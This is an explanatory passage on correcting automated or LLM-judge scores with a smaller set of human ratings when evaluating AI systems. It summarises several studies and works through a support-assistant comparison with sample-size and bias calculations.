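*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to AI models and describes the gain as a larger effective sample size. If the correlation between the score and human ratings is 0.9, 400 ratings combined with the score are as informative as about 2,100 ratings alone. If it is 0.3, they are as informative as about 440.

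Most published correlations with users' ratings are nearer the low end. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI overviews, correctness correlated at 0.29 with satisfaction on the search engine, which would reduce the number of ratings needed by 8%. Their best system, which also used behaviour, reached 0.46, which would reduce the number by 21%. A high correlation across systems doesn't help, because the correction depends on how well the score predicts ratings of one system's answers.

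*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested an earlier version of the method on summaries and answers to questions. With older scores, such as word overlap with a reference, the method saved only 7% to 13% of the human ratings. On the question-answering task, word overlap ranked the systems well, but for one system its correlation with human judgments of single answers was only 0.31. Word overlap rarely gave a wrong answer a high score, but 56% of all the answers were correct and still scored below 0.5.

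A better score would have saved more ratings, but the fraction saved can't exceed the square of the noise ceiling. On the question-answering task, nearly half of the variance in the judgments came from people disagreeing about the same answer, so even a perfect score could have saved only about 51% of the ratings.

A team can raise this limit by giving people a clearer task. When Chaganty and colleagues had people edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it from 1 to 3, the noise fell by about two-thirds relative to the real differences. But each edited summary cost about $0.40, versus $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing needed is not quite the same as quality.

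### What the correction assumes

The rated answers must be a random sample of the answers the team wants to know about, which voluntary ratings rarely are. If dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave a rating, the human mean is too low, and the formula carries that error into the corrected mean.

The automated score must also be independent of the ratings used to correct it. A team that fits a regression to 400 ratings and then measures the regression's error on the same 400 will underestimate that error. The team should fit the regression to one set of ratings and correct it with another.

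A reference-answer check can score only answers to questions that have a reference, so users would have to rate answers to those same questions. The corrected mean would describe live requests only if the test had a similar mix of questions. To correct a score on live requests, a team needs a grader that works without a curated reference, such as an LLM judge with access to the company's own documents.

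A team also can't skip the ratings and subtract a bias it merely assumes. LLM judges have a reputation for favouring long answers, and one proposed correction is to deduct points for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) tested this on news summaries with human quality scores. People had rated the longer summaries higher (correlation 0.79), and the deduction lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Favouring length was partly correct here, which could only be established from the human scores.

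### Comparing systems with fewer votes

The same idea works for preferences between two systems. Suppose that when users prefer system A's answer, an automated score also favours it 80% of the time, and that when users prefer B's answer, the score wrongly favours A 40% of the time. If *p* is the share of users' choices that A wins, the score will favour A in a share

$$m=0.8\,p+0.4\,(1-p)$$

of the comparisons. If *m* is 58%, then *p* is only 45%. The score puts A ahead, but after the correction B wins.

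Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, built a procedure on this kind of calculation, with ties as a third outcome:

1. The automated score compares the two systems' answers to every test input.
2. People compare a small batch of the same answers.
3. The overlap between the two shows how often the score makes each kind of mistake.
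4. A statistical model combines the human choices with the corrected automated ones, allowing for uncertainty about the error rates.
5. If one system is clearly ahead, the comparison ends. If not, people judge another batch.

The researchers tested the procedure on chatbots, summaries and translations from before 2023. Without correction, the automated scores gave the same result as a full human evaluation for only about half of the pairs of systems. With the procedure, the researchers needed about half the usual number of human ratings, and their results never reversed those of the full human evaluation.

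Most of that reduction came from stopping early on easy pairs. With human ratings alone, the same procedure used 43% of the usual number of ratings on average. Adding the automated scores lowered this to 40%, and a simulated ideal score lowered it only to 38%.

Stopping early can also mean declaring a winner too soon. In 35% of all pairs of translation systems, the procedure declared a winner although the full set of human ratings showed no significant difference. This happened even without the automated scores, so they weren't the cause. Checking the result after every batch makes an apparent winner more likely to emerge by chance, so a team that works this way should require stronger evidence at each check.

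In a newer test, automated scores saved more. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to sites like Arena, which show some pairs of models more often than others. Its method, PP-Rank, divides each vote by the probability of showing that pair, so a vote on a pair shown 5% of the time counts as 20, and a vote on a pair shown 20% of the time counts as 5. Without this weighting, the pairs shown most often would have too much influence on the ranking.

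In one experiment, PP-Rank ranked ten models using 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 further requests that only a panel of LLM judges had assessed. Compared with using the votes alone, it reduced the average squared error of the models' ratings by 35.6% and recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials instead of 29%. When the ranking used only the judges, intervals that should have contained the true gap between two models 90% of the time practically never did for at least one pair.

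Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so reducing it by 35.6% is equivalent to getting the same accuracy with about 36% fewer votes. But a reward model cast these votes, and an AI model may predict another model's choices more easily than a person's. When Han and Kim compared LLM judges with real Arena votes, the median κ was 0.22. If κ is treated as a correlation, that level of agreement would reduce the number of votes needed by only about 5%.

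In a second simulation, with four models, Sargent and colleagues used the extra precision to cut costs by comparing the expensive models less often. A perfect judge cut the cost by 53%, a judge halfway between perfect and useless cut it by 14%, and a useless judge cut it by 0.2%.

### Choosing between two versions of a support assistant

Suppose an online shop wants to replace version A of its support assistant with version B, which gives shorter answers and asks more questions. On 1,000 support questions with reference answers, version A gets 91% right and version B 90%, a difference well within the margin of error. Staff then read the wrong answers and count those that could cost a customer money. They find four from version A and 19 from version B, 14 of which quote an old refund period.

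The team had decided beforehand not to release any version with more than ten such errors, so it fixes the refund document and tests version B again. It uses 1,000 new questions, because success on the old ones might only show that the team had fixed those particular answers. This time it finds five serious errors. The true rate could still be nearly 12 per 1,000, so staff will keep looking for serious errors during the trial.

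The shop has used the reference check to catch errors that customers might overlook. To find out which version customers prefer, it now assigns each new conversation to one version at random and asks a random sample of customers whether the answer solved their problem. It needs about 2,250 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 62% to 66%. An LLM judge with access to the shop's policies also scores the rated conversations and another 10,000 for each version.

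| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, unrated conversations | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Judge's mean, rated conversations | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Customers' mean, rated conversations | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.617 | 0.66 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the judge's scores and the customers' ratings. Version B leads by 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 7.0, although the judge scored version A higher. If the shop had measured the judge's error only on version A and subtracted the same 0.19 from version B's score, it would have estimated version B at 0.59 and kept version A, the worse version.

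Some customers the shop asks won't reply. The team can compare the judge's scores for those who replied and those who didn't, and check how many in each group contacted support again within a week. If version B's customers contact support again more often, its higher ratings may come from a pleasant manner, or may be higher because unhappy customers left before answering.

Before switching, staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations in which version B's customers said they were satisfied. If they find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors in such conversations is probably below 1%. The shop then has good reason to choose version B. If the interval had included zero, the shop could reasonably have chosen between the versions based on cost, or kept version A to spare its customers a change.

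### When to repeat the correction

The shop must measure the error again for every new version it compares. Deriu and colleagues found that an automated score's mistakes differ from one pair of systems to the next, so a correction for one pair doesn't carry over to another. Measuring the error for several versions does show a team how much it varies. At the shop, the error was 0.19 for version A and 0.12 for version B, so a two-point difference in the judge's score doesn't show which version customers prefer.

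A new grader also needs a new correction, as does an existing grader with new instructions or a new underlying model. So does a grader whose shop has changed its policies or started selling a different kind of product, or whose score developers have used as a target, because the old ratings show errors on answers unlike the current ones.

The error can grow even if the company changes nothing. As Arena's voters got used to better answers, they became more likely to reject both answers from the same pairs of models. If satisfaction with version A fell from 62% to 52% for this reason, the judge's mean would stay at 0.80 and the old correction would still give 0.61. With 400 new ratings a month, the shop would have about an 80% chance of noticing a drop that large from one month to the next.

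Reweighted benchmarks and regression formulas go out of date more slowly in some respects. Gan and colleagues point out that a team can add new test items and refit the weights with its existing ratings, as long as it can run the rated models on those items. But it has to collect new ratings for substantially new kinds of models.

However good the judge gets, some human ratings are still needed. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a site lets the share of votes on a pair of models shrink towards zero, its estimate of which one wins can't keep improving at the usual rate. The proof assumes only that people's choices are partly unpredictable, as they are when two users give different answers to the same question.
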